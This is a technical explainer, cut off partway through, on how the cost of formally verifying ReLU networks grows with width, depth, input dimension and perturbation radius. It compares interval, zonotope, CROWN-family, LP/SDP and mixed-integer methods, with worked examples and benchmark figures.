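# How the cost of verifying a neural network grows with width, depth, input dimension and perturbation radius

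## What a verification query asks and how its cost is counted

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot prove this because it checks only the inputs somebody chose, and a change too small for a person to notice can be enough to flip a network's answer. A verifier is a program that reads the network's weights and tries to determine whether the network behaves correctly on the whole set at once. This often works for small networks, but while some proofs finish in a second, others run for days, and some never finish.

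ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the field's oldest test cases and shows why verification is useful. Its advisories originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that such simulations cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a network with continuous inputs, and they built a verifier, also called Reluplex, to look for a proof instead.

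### The network and the query

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which replaces negative inputs with 0 and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Layer i, with weight matrix Wᵢ and bias vector bᵢ, computes vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The output layer normally omits the ReLU.

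Width is the number of neurons in a layer, depth the number of hidden layers, and the parameter count the total of all weights and biases. Joining two layers of width w takes w² weights, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameter count while doubling the depth roughly doubles it. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which comes to 300 ReLUs and 13,305 parameters. (Conventions for depth differ. Katz and colleagues count the input and output layers too, and call the same network eight layers deep.)

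A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. The running example is local robustness, where the allowed inputs are those obtained from a reference input, such as a correctly classified photograph, by changing each coordinate by at most ε in either direction. These inputs form a box with sides of length 2ε, called the ε-box, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same everywhere inside it. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, express this using a margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival. The network is robust on the box exactly when the smallest margin there is positive, so the query is a minimisation problem in which only the sign of the minimum matters.

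A query may let only some of the input coordinates vary, and the number that can vary is its effective input dimension. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly competition's queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some let a single pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 input values vary. The parameter count is the same in both cases, an early sign that it is a poor guide to difficulty.

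### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (a concrete input in the set on which the property fails), or neither. Because the program searches for a counterexample, the literature labels a proved query "unsat" and a refuted one "sat". Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, trace this convention to the community that builds logic solvers. Adversarial attacks search directly for a violating input and find many counterexamples quickly, but Brix, Müller and colleagues warn that a failed attack does not prove that the property holds.

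Refuting a property and proving it take different amounts of computation because a verifier can stop searching as soon as it finds a counterexample, but a proof must cover the whole input set. For this reason, Troxell and colleagues regard robust but difficult queries as the harder and more informative test of a verifier.

An incomplete verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the output, usually in polynomial time. It returns a proof if the bounds are good enough and "unknown" otherwise. A complete verifier continues from there, typically by branch and bound. It splits the query into subproblems, computes bounds for each, and keeps splitting those that remain unresolved. With enough time, exact arithmetic and correct code, it always reaches an answer. In practice, time is limited, so complete verifiers also leave some queries undecided. When Troxell and colleagues ran popular verifiers on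 queries whose answers they knew by construction, they found several problems with numerical tolerances and one bug.

### A network small enough to do by hand

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, illustrate their methods on a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), y = −a − b

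The property to prove is y > −5, so y + 5 serves as the margin. Bunel and colleagues centre their box on the origin. Moving the reference input to (1, 1) is more instructive because the ReLUs then change from stable to unstable as the box grows.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation. It carries a lower and an upper bound for each quantity forward through the network, one layer at a time. At ε = 0.5, both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Their sum lies between 1 and 3, so the first ReLU passes it through unchanged and a is also between 1 and 3. The second ReLU receives a value between −3 and −1, so b is 0. Hence y lies between −3 and −1, which is above −5 and completes the proof. Both neurons are stable here, meaning that each acts as a linear function over the whole box, and in this network that makes the bounds exact.

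At ε = 1.4 the inputs range from −0.4 to 2.4 and their sum from −0.8 to 4.8. That range straddles zero, so the first neuron is unstable, meaning it is on for some inputs in the box and off for others. The second neuron, with a range from −4.8 to 0.8, is unstable too. Interval arithmetic gives a ≤ 4.8 and b ≤ 0.8, so y ≥ −5.6. This bound is too low to prove the property, so an incomplete verifier would stop here and return "unknown".

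The property still holds, because at most one of a and b is positive at any input, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂| and never falls below −4.8. The interval bound is too loose because it adds the largest a, which occurs at the corner (2.4, 2.4), to the largest b, which occurs at the opposite corner (−0.4, −0.4), although no single input produces both. The difference of 0.8 between the computed bound and the true worst case is the relaxation gap.

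Splitting the first neuron into two cases completes the proof. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron's input is at most zero, so b = 0 and y ≥ −4.8. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, a = 0 and b ≤ 0.8, so y ≥ −0.8. Both bounds exceed −5, and the two cases cover the box. The split adds two subproblems to the failed first pass. The first case works only if the verifier applies the new constraint to b as well as to a. If it recomputed plain intervals from the unchanged input box, it would again get b ≤ 0.8 and y ≥ −5.6.

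| ε | Range entering the first ReLU | Interval lower bound on y | True minimum of y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 3 | −3 | −3 | proved in one pass |
| 1.4 | −0.8 to 4.8 | −5.6 | −4.8 | proved after one split |
| 1.6 | −1.2 to 5.2 | −6.4 | −5.2 | counterexample at (2.6, 2.6) |

For this network, one interval pass proves the property up to ε = 1.25, and the property is false from ε = 1.5 on. Between these values the property is true, but one pass cannot prove it, so the verifier has to search. Two unstable ReLUs allow at most four on/off combinations, and n of them allow up to 2ⁿ.

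### Four measures of cost

Budgets usually limit wall-clock time, but it transfers badly between settings. In the results listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), nnenum takes between 1.3 and 2 seconds on each of the first dozen or so ACAS Xu queries, α,β-CROWN a little under 8, and NeuralSAT a little over 18. Each tool's time barely changes from query to query, so it probably reflects start-up and loading more than proving, and differences among these times are a poor measure of difficulty. A single run can also mislead. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that slight changes to the input can send a solver down a different search path, with a widely different runtime.

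A verification run can run out of memory before it reaches its time limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, bounded the output of a network with an input dimension of 4,096 and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The main weight matrix takes about 4 GB, but peak GPU memory was almost 27 GB with a batch of 2,048 inputs.

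The number of subproblems depends less on the machine than runtime does, but runtime also depends on how long each subproblem takes. It is roughly the number of subproblems times the time spent on each, less whatever runs in parallel. Verifiers can reduce one factor by increasing the other. On ACAS Xu queries, Bunel and colleagues measured 1.5 milliseconds per subproblem for an older tool, Planet, and 1.81 seconds for their own best method, about 1,200 times as long. Because tighter bounds made most of the splitting unnecessary, their method still solved 98.4% of the ACAS Xu properties within an hour, while the best earlier method solved 79.3% in two hours.

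The timeout rate is the share of queries still undecided when the time limit expires, so it can be interpreted only alongside that limit and the hardware used. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that, with 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, 1% of queries timed out on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets and 5% on TaxiNet, a vision model for taxiing aircraft. The TaxiNet runs had no GPU and the others did, so hardware may explain as much of the gap as the network does.

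Some queries also end undecided well before the time limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) used a limit of 900 seconds in its experiments. More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near that limit, but almost a third came in the first few seconds because many of the tools reject a large number of the queries, and more time would not have changed those early verdicts.

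### What happens to averages when runs hit the limit

Suppose ten queries take 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on up to 512, under a limit of 600 seconds. All ten finish, and the mean is 102 seconds. If a larger network makes every query take exactly eight times as long, the three slowest need 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 seconds and hit the limit. The other seven finish with a mean of 145 seconds, so the average over finished runs grows by a factor of only 1.4.

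Counting each unfinished run as 600 seconds gives a mean of 282 seconds. This brings the measured growth closer to the correct factor of 8, but only to 2.8. The median grows from 24 to 192 seconds, which is the correct factor, and it stays reliable as long as clearly fewer than half the runs time out.

Published averages can also leave out runs that timed out. Katz and colleagues tried to prove one ACAS Xu property on 45 networks. Reluplex finished on 41, in about 9,600 seconds on average, and timed out on 4. In the same experiments, it took 180,288 seconds (50 hours) to finish a different property, so the time limit for that property must have been at least that long. If the same limit applied to the four unfinished runs, the mean over all 45 networks is at least 24,800 seconds, more than two and a half times the mean for the finished runs.

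Comparisons between tools have a similar problem. In the experiments of *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, the new tool finished 2,674 queries and the old one 1,618, but every measure other than timeouts covers only the queries that both solved. The speed comparison therefore leaves out at least 1,056 queries that only the new tool finished. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) is more careful about search depth, and gives no average branch length where timeouts occurred because the search tree had not finished growing. Bunel and colleagues use what is probably the least misleading display, a curve of the share of queries solved against the time allowed. Unfinished runs keep this curve below 100%, so no runtime has to be invented for them.

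### The NP-completeness result

Katz and colleagues also gave the theorem that papers on verification routinely cite. It states that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, which is the search for a counterexample, is NP-complete. Their proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a network, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT fast, and no fast solver for 3-SAT is known. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in both halves of the proof. It also shows that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound. These results concern the worst case over all networks and properties, and do not predict the runtime of a given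 query. An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, around 10⁹⁰, yet Reluplex proved one property on 42 such networks with an average of 570 splits and five minutes each. On one network with ε = 0.1, it needed 863 seconds for the box around one reference input and 14,560 seconds for the box around another.

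## The cost of one bounding pass

Most verifiers bound the margin over the whole input set once before they split anything. Methods for this pass range from those that take about as much computation as running the network twice to those that can occupy a computing cluster.

The counts below are for a network with L weight matrices of size n × n, so the input and output also have n coordinates. Running the network on one input uses each weight once, which takes n²L multiplications, or 437,500 for seven layers of 250 neurons.

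### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic, the method used in the hand-worked example, takes the least computation. An efficient version stores a centre and a radius for each neuron. At each layer it multiplies the centres by the weight matrix W and the radii by |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W's entries, then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. The pass takes 2n²L multiplications and stores two extra numbers per neuron.

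As in the hand-worked example, the bounds are loose where neurons share inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example is a layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from two inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum of the two results between −4 and 4, but that sum equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

### Zonotopes

A verifier that uses zonotopes avoids this mistake. It writes each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of error terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1 and may appear in many neurons. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) describes how to carry this form through a network. The verifier starts with one error term per varying input. It applies weight matrices to the coefficients exactly, so the x₂ terms in the example above cancel. Stable ReLUs need no approximation either.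 For each unstable ReLU, the verifier substitutes a sloping band that contains the ReLU's graph and adds a new error term to cover the band's height.

Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible output is 2. Only the second ReLU is unstable, with an input between −1 and 1, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 + 1 = 3. The narrowest band around that ReLU has slope ½ and lowers the bound to 2.5. (Athavale and colleagues use a band twice as high and get 3 again, so the choice of band matters.)

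The coefficients form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per error term. If every neuron is stable, the matrix keeps n columns and the pass takes about n³(L − 1) multiplications. If every neuron is unstable, each layer adds n columns, and the total rises to about n³L(L − 1)/2, with up to n²L coefficients in memory.

On a small network the resulting bounds can be quite good. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, computed robustness radii for an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. When the zonotope method certified a radius, it was between 44% and 100% of the exact one. Each call took under a second, compared with 11 seconds for a complete method. They could not repeat the comparison on a larger convolutional network because the complete method had not produced exact radii after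 several days.

### Backward linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which works backward from the output to the input. When an unstable ReLU receives a value z between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN bounds the output from above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph, and from below by the line az. It sets a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between this lower line and the graph.

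To bound a neuron, CROWN writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces each output by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight. It repeats this backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the input. The minimum of that function over the ε-box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so finding it needs no search. According to Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, DeepPoly chooses the slopes of its lines as CROWN does. It also accounts for floating-point rounding.

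In the hand-worked network, this removes the need to split. At ε = 1.4, the sum s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.8 and 4.8. The upper lines are a ≤ 6(s + 0.8)/7 and b ≤ (4.8 − s)/7, so y = −a − b is at least −(5s + 9.6)/7. This lower bound is smallest at s = 4.8, where it equals −4.8, the true minimum of y. Interval arithmetic gave a looser bound of −5.6.

The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must bound every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. Bounding all n neurons of layer k backwards means multiplying an n × n coefficient matrix by k − 1 weight matrices in turn, at n³ multiplications each. Summed over all layers, this gives

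n³ · (0 + 1 + … + (L − 1)) = n³L(L − 1)/2

for one bound direction, either all lower bounds or all upper bounds. Dividing by n²L shows that one direction costs as much as (L − 1)n/2 forward passes. For seven layers of 250 neurons that is 328 million multiplications, or 750 forward passes, and both directions together cost 1,500. Zhang and colleagues state the same growth as O(m²n³) for m layers, and so does *Certified but Private* (2026). Doubling the width multiplies the cost by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four.

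Measured times roughly follow the formula. On one CPU thread, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 3.57 seconds per image for a four-layer MNIST network of width 1,024, and 49.28 seconds for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network of width 2,048. The second time is 13.8 times the first, while the formula predicts a factor of 20. An exact match would be surprising, since the two networks have inputs of different sizes and each time appears to cover a whole binary search over ε, possibly with different numbers of steps.

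A verifier can avoid most of this work by bounding the hidden neurons with intervals and going backwards only from the final margin. That backward pass carries a single row of coefficients and takes about n²(L − 1) multiplications, fewer than running the network once takes. The resulting bounds are looser, and the loss of tightness grows quickly with depth.

### Memory

During a backward pass, the verifier keeps the weights and at least one coefficient matrix in memory. For L layers of width n, storing C coefficient matrices at once brings the total to about (L + C)n² numbers, the estimate Vorobyov and Ilyushin use. At width 8,192, four layers of weights take about 1 GB in 32-bit precision.

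Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of 14.8 GB on a single GPU for such a network. At half the width the peak was 3.8 GB, so memory grew with n², as the formula predicts. But going from four to eight layers at width 4,096 raised the peak from 3.8 to 16.7 GB, a factor of 4.4, although the formula allows at most a doubling. They attribute part of the excess to buffers that the software library allocates and to fragmented memory. A realistic memory estimate for this library is therefore roughly 15 to 30 times the size of the weights.

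### Optimised slopes: α-CROWN

CROWN chooses the lower slope by a heuristic, which can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic. For the upper bound on y in the hand-worked network at ε = 1.4, the heuristic sets the slope to 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second. Then a ≥ s and b ≥ 0, so y ≤ −s, which can be as large as 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives the true maximum of 0, as does the backward pass with slope 0 for both ReLUs.

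α-CROWN treats each lower slope as an adjustable parameter between 0 and 1 and improves the bound by gradient ascent. Every setting of the slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop whenever it likes. If it adjusts only the slopes for the final margin, each step costs about as much as a few runs of the network. If it also improves the bounds on hidden neurons, T steps cost at least T times as much as CROWN, plus the cost of the gradients.

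Memory use also grows. If each bounded neuron has its own slopes for all the layers before it, there are n²L(L − 1)/2 slopes per direction. For seven layers of 250 neurons, this is 1.3 million, three times the number of weights. Verifiers that split queries also need separate slopes for every subproblem they process together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes of an MNIST network with only 1.5 MB of weights took up about 1.5 GB.

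### Linear and semidefinite programming

A linear program (LP) can include both lower constraints, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, instead of choosing one, along with the upper line. These three constraints define a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. A solver then minimises the margin subject to all the triangles at once.

For the tightest result, the verifier must also use LPs to find l and u for every hidden neuron. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 10,000 LPs per image. At 10 seconds per LP, ten images would take roughly 11 days on one processor. They also found that the time per LP rises with the network's width and depth and with the neuron's position. A solver that exploits the layered structure needs on the order of n³k operations per iteration for a neuron in layer k. Computing both bounds for every neuron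 therefore takes about n⁴L² operations per iteration, n times as many as CROWN needs, and a solver needs many iterations.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, found a way to reach the same optimum with less computation. They attach a penalty weight to each of the network's equations and minimise over these weights instead. The resulting problem is convex, has no constraints and grows linearly with the number of neurons. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, so the result is useful even if the minimisation stops early.

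Semidefinite programming (SDP) begins by writing the ReLU as a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. Because the last condition contains products of unknowns, the relaxation replaces every product of two neurons with an entry of a new matrix and requires only that this matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has about n²L² entries, or 4 million for seven layers of 250 neurons and their inputs. Factorising it once takes on the order of n³L³ operations, and a general-purpose solver does at least that much work in each iteration. Salman and colleagues note that an LP gives a better bound when a layer has only one neuron, while SDP gives a better bound in other cases because it accounts for interactions between neurons in the same layer.

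### How the gap grows with depth and radius

A bounding pass that runs in polynomial time fails to prove some properties that are true. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem, so a fast method has to accept a relaxation gap on some queries. The larger the gap, the more often a fast pass returns "unknown".

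Interval bounds can loosen exponentially with depth. In a network where every layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU on, two layers double each input's range, but interval arithmetic quadruples it. After ten layers, the true radius has grown by a factor of 32 and the interval radius by a factor of 1,024.

Width makes this much worse. A 256 × 256 matrix whose entries are all 1/16 or −1/16 can return the original input when applied twice. After two layers of this matrix, the true radius is still ε, but the interval radius is 256ε. After four layers, the interval radius is 65,536ε. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that interval widths grow as ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W| in absolute value. ρ is 2 in the earlier example and 16 in this one.

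They also tested real networks, dividing CROWN's work between two GPUs and using intervals for some of the hidden bounds. With ε = 0.02 and a width of 256, the intervals loosened the output bounds of a four-layer MNIST network by up to 5.6 and those of a six-layer network by up to 792, enough to make the six-layer bounds worthless.

Linear bounds deteriorate more slowly, but for a related reason. Salman and colleagues explain that a loose bound in an early layer widens the ranges l to u in later layers, which loosens the relaxations there. Zhang and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.026 on a three-layer MNIST network of width 1,024 and 0.010 on a four-layer one. The two networks may also have different true radii, which could account for some of the drop.

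A larger perturbation radius ε makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each of them. Consider a ReLU whose input ranges over c ± r, with c > 0, where r grows with ε. Up to r = c, the neuron is stable and adds no gap. Beyond that, the upper line lies (r² − c²)/(2r) above the ReLU at its kink. For c = 1, this gap is 0.75 at r = 2 and 1.875 at r = 4.

### The convex relaxation barrier

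Salman and colleagues showed that neither a better choice of lines nor a better solver can close the gap as long as a method relaxes each activation separately, using only the range of that activation's own input. Such a method can do no better than the LP with the tightest hidden bounds, a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier. The limit applies to intervals, zonotopes, CROWN, DeepPoly and α-CROWN, and they proved that it also applies to the dual formulation of Dvijotham and colleagues.

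To see how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved the full LP for every neuron on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, which took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared it with a greedy backward pass that uses fixed slopes, PGD (a strong gradient-based attack) and an exact solver with a one-hour limit. The results below are for one normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, so only ε changes between rows. Percentages are of the whole test set.

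| ε | Correct and not broken by PGD | Proved by greedy pass | Proved by full LP | Proved by exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89.9% | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.03 | 79.6% | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| 0.05 | 46.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 6.0% |

The full LP proves robustness for 82% of the images that survive the attack at ε = 0.02, 43% at 0.03 and 4% at 0.05. Some of the unproven images may have counterexamples that PGD missed, but that cannot explain the whole shortfall. At ε = 0.03, the exact solver proved robustness for images that the full LP could not, amounting to 17% of the test set, and it might have proved more with more time.

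Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, using only ten images per data set because the LPs took so much computation. PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10, and less than 1.5 times on MNIST networks trained to be easy to certify. The full LP certified a larger radius than the greedy pass in every case, but always a smaller one than PGD's.

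Methods that get past the barrier use information that the triangle leaves out. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* still relaxes one neuron at a time, but relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The network of Athavale and colleagues shows why this helps. The triangle uses only the fact that x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so it allows the second ReLU to output 0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the real output is 0. This is why even the LP gives 2.5 as the network's largest output. The constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂ holds everywhere in the input box and excludes that point. Adding it lowers the bound to 2, the exact answer. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, so the algorithms add them only as needed. On a standard set of benchmark networks, the fast version gave better results than the strongest possible method within the barrier.

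Multi-neuron methods constrain several ReLUs in a layer jointly, which excludes combinations of outputs that no single input can produce. SDP does this for all pairs of neurons. Other methods use small groups, because k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations and an exact joint description quickly becomes too large as k grows. Splitting a query also overcomes the barrier, since fixing a ReLU as on or off removes its triangle relaxation.

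### Choosing a method

The table gives the cost of computing both lower and upper bounds for L layers of width n. The LP and SDP entries are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Method | Multiplications | Numbers stored besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2n²L | 2nL |
| Zonotopes | n³(L − 1) to n³L(L − 1)/2 | n² to n²L |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | n³L(L − 1) | Cn² |
| α-CROWN, T steps on all bounds | at least T times CROWN | as CROWN, plus up to n²L(L − 1) slopes |
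| LP for every neuron | n⁴L² per solver iteration | n²L |
| SDP | at least n³L³ per solver iteration | n²L² |

An interval pass is always worth trying first because it takes almost no compute, although on a deep network it will rarely succeed unless ε is tiny or the network was trained for interval verification. CROWN is the next step if there is time for n³L(L − 1) multiplications and memory for 15 to 30 times the size of the weights. Otherwise, the practical option is to use intervals for the hidden neurons and a backward pass for the margin alone.

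How far to go beyond CROWN depends on how close the query is to failing. The smallest radius r at which an attack succeeds gives a practical estimate of this. Going by the factors of 1.5 to 5 that Salman and colleagues measured, a single backward pass will probably prove the property if ε is below r/5. Between r/5 and about r/1.5, optimising the slopes is worth the extra time, though some queries will still need splitting. Above r/1.5, solving LPs for every neuron is likely to waste time that would be better spent on splitting or on joint constraints. These thresholds are based on a few dozen small networks and ten images per data set. A backward pass may fail well below r/5 on deeper networks.

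## How many subproblems the search must solve

When the first bounding pass returns "unknown", a complete verifier starts splitting the query. The time this takes is roughly

T ≈ N · t / p

where N is the number of subproblems, t is the time to bound one of them and p is the number that the hardware bounds at once. The method and the network's size largely determine t, and p depends mainly on the GPU. N is much harder to predict, because two queries on the same network can need one subproblem and a billion.

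The ratio p/t is a throughput, which can be measured in a short trial run. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) processed about 14,000 subproblems per second in two runs of 22 and 29 hours on small control networks. At that rate, a verifier can process 8.4 million subproblems in ten minutes and 1.2 billion in a day. A tree in which every branch splits h times contains 2ʰ⁺¹ − 1 subproblems, so ten minutes is enough for 22 levels of splitting, and a day, which is 144 times as long, is enough for 29.

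### Splitting on neurons

To split on a neuron, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. *PREMAP* (2024) notes that an exact linear function then replaces the ReLU's relaxation in each subproblem. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a single affine function, and *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that the property is then easy to check. With k unstable neurons, the search tree therefore ends after at most k levels and has at most 2ᵏ leaves.

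Stable neurons never need splitting. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) compares a network of 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need splitting, with a network of 200 ReLUs, all of which need splitting. The larger network is likely to be much easier to verify, because its search tree has at most 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) leaves, while the smaller network's has up to 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰). Each additional neuron that a better bounding pass proves stable halves the maximum number of leaves, so ten more reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

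### Splitting on inputs

The verifier can instead split the input box. In the hand-worked network at ε = 1.4, each input ranges from −0.4 to 2.4, and one interval pass gives y ≥ −5.6, which is below the required −5. Splitting the range of x₁ at 1 gives two boxes. In the lower one, x₁ + x₂ lies between −0.8 and 3.4, so y ≥ −3.4 − 0.8 = −4.2. In the upper one, the sum lies between 0.6 and 4.8, both neurons are stable and y ≥ −4.8. Both bounds exceed −5, so one split completes the proof. Plain intervals are enough here because each box is smaller than the original, whereas after a neuron split the verifier had to apply an extra constraint.

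The disadvantage is that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the effective input dimension d. Halving every side of a d-dimensional box makes 2ᵈ pieces, and m rounds of this make 2ᵈᵐ. With five inputs, one round makes 32 pieces and three rounds make 32,768. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, one round makes about 10²³⁶. Verifiers make fewer pieces by cutting one side at a time and only where a subproblem is still open, but they still can't cut every side when there are hundreds.

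Input splitting also has no fixed limit on the number of levels, whereas neuron splitting always stops after k levels. Input splitting finishes if the smallest margin is above zero, because the bounds become exact as the boxes shrink, but a margin just above zero can require very small boxes.

Some verifiers split either inputs or neurons, depending on the problem. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, PyRAT splits inputs for smaller networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues split inputs for ACAS Xu and other queries with few inputs, and split neurons for image classifiers.

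### Mixed-integer programming

The first complete method to handle networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs left the splitting to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each unstable ReLU a variable q that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output a, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uq, a ≤ z − l(1 − q).

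Setting q = 0 forces a = 0, and setting q = 1 forces a = z. If q may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation from the previous section. The solver first solves this relaxation as an LP, then splits on a q whose value in the solution is fractional.

Before the search, the verifier bounds each neuron with intervals, then solves LPs only for the neurons that are still unstable. It also drops any rival class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score. The table gives averages per image for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, on eight CPU cores with a limit of 1,200 seconds.

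| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Rival classes dropped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Fully connected, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to verification time. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better one, but it can't explain the last two rows, where the fully connected network has slightly fewer unstable neurons and takes almost seven times as long. That network's true average time is even higher, because about 16% of its images reached the time limit. It probably takes longer partly because the verifier could not drop any rival class for it.

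For the first network, the bound is 2¹²¹ leaves, or about 3 × 10³⁶. The solver explored 1.9 nodes on average, and none for at least half of the images. It spent 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds computing bounds and 0.08 seconds searching. These times are now mainly of historical interest, but the node count still shows that the actual search can be far smaller than the 2ᵏ bound.

### β-CROWN

Bound propagation avoids solving an LP for every subproblem, but ordinary CROWN makes poor use of a split. It can replace the split ReLU with a line, but it still minimises the final linear function over the whole input box, including inputs that the split has excluded.

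Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the subproblem requires x ≥ 0, and the backward pass gives x + 0.5 as a lower bound on the margin. The minimum of this bound over the whole interval is −0.5, so the proof fails. But since x ≥ 0 in this subproblem, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 never increases the bound, so the margin is also at least x + 0.5 − βx. With β = 1 this equals 0.5 for every x, which proves the subproblem.

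β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, attaches one such β to every split neuron and improves all of them by gradient ascent, together with the slopes of α-CROWN. The method runs on a GPU about as efficiently as CROWN does, and the resulting search was up to 1,000 times as fast as LP-based branch and bound. Much of that gain comes from a smaller t and a larger p rather than from a smaller tree.

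In principle, β-CROWN can also tighten the bounds on hidden neurons in each subproblem. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues explain that implementations usually keep the hidden bounds from the first pass, because recomputing them takes too long. For one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, so a tree of 10,000 subproblems would take more than a day without parallelism.

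### Cutting planes: GCP-CROWN and BICCOS

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that excludes some points allowed by the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. For example, if two neurons can never both be off, then q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1. Adding this constraint excludes relaxed solutions such as q₁ = q₂ = 0.4, which can tighten the bound in many subproblems at once.

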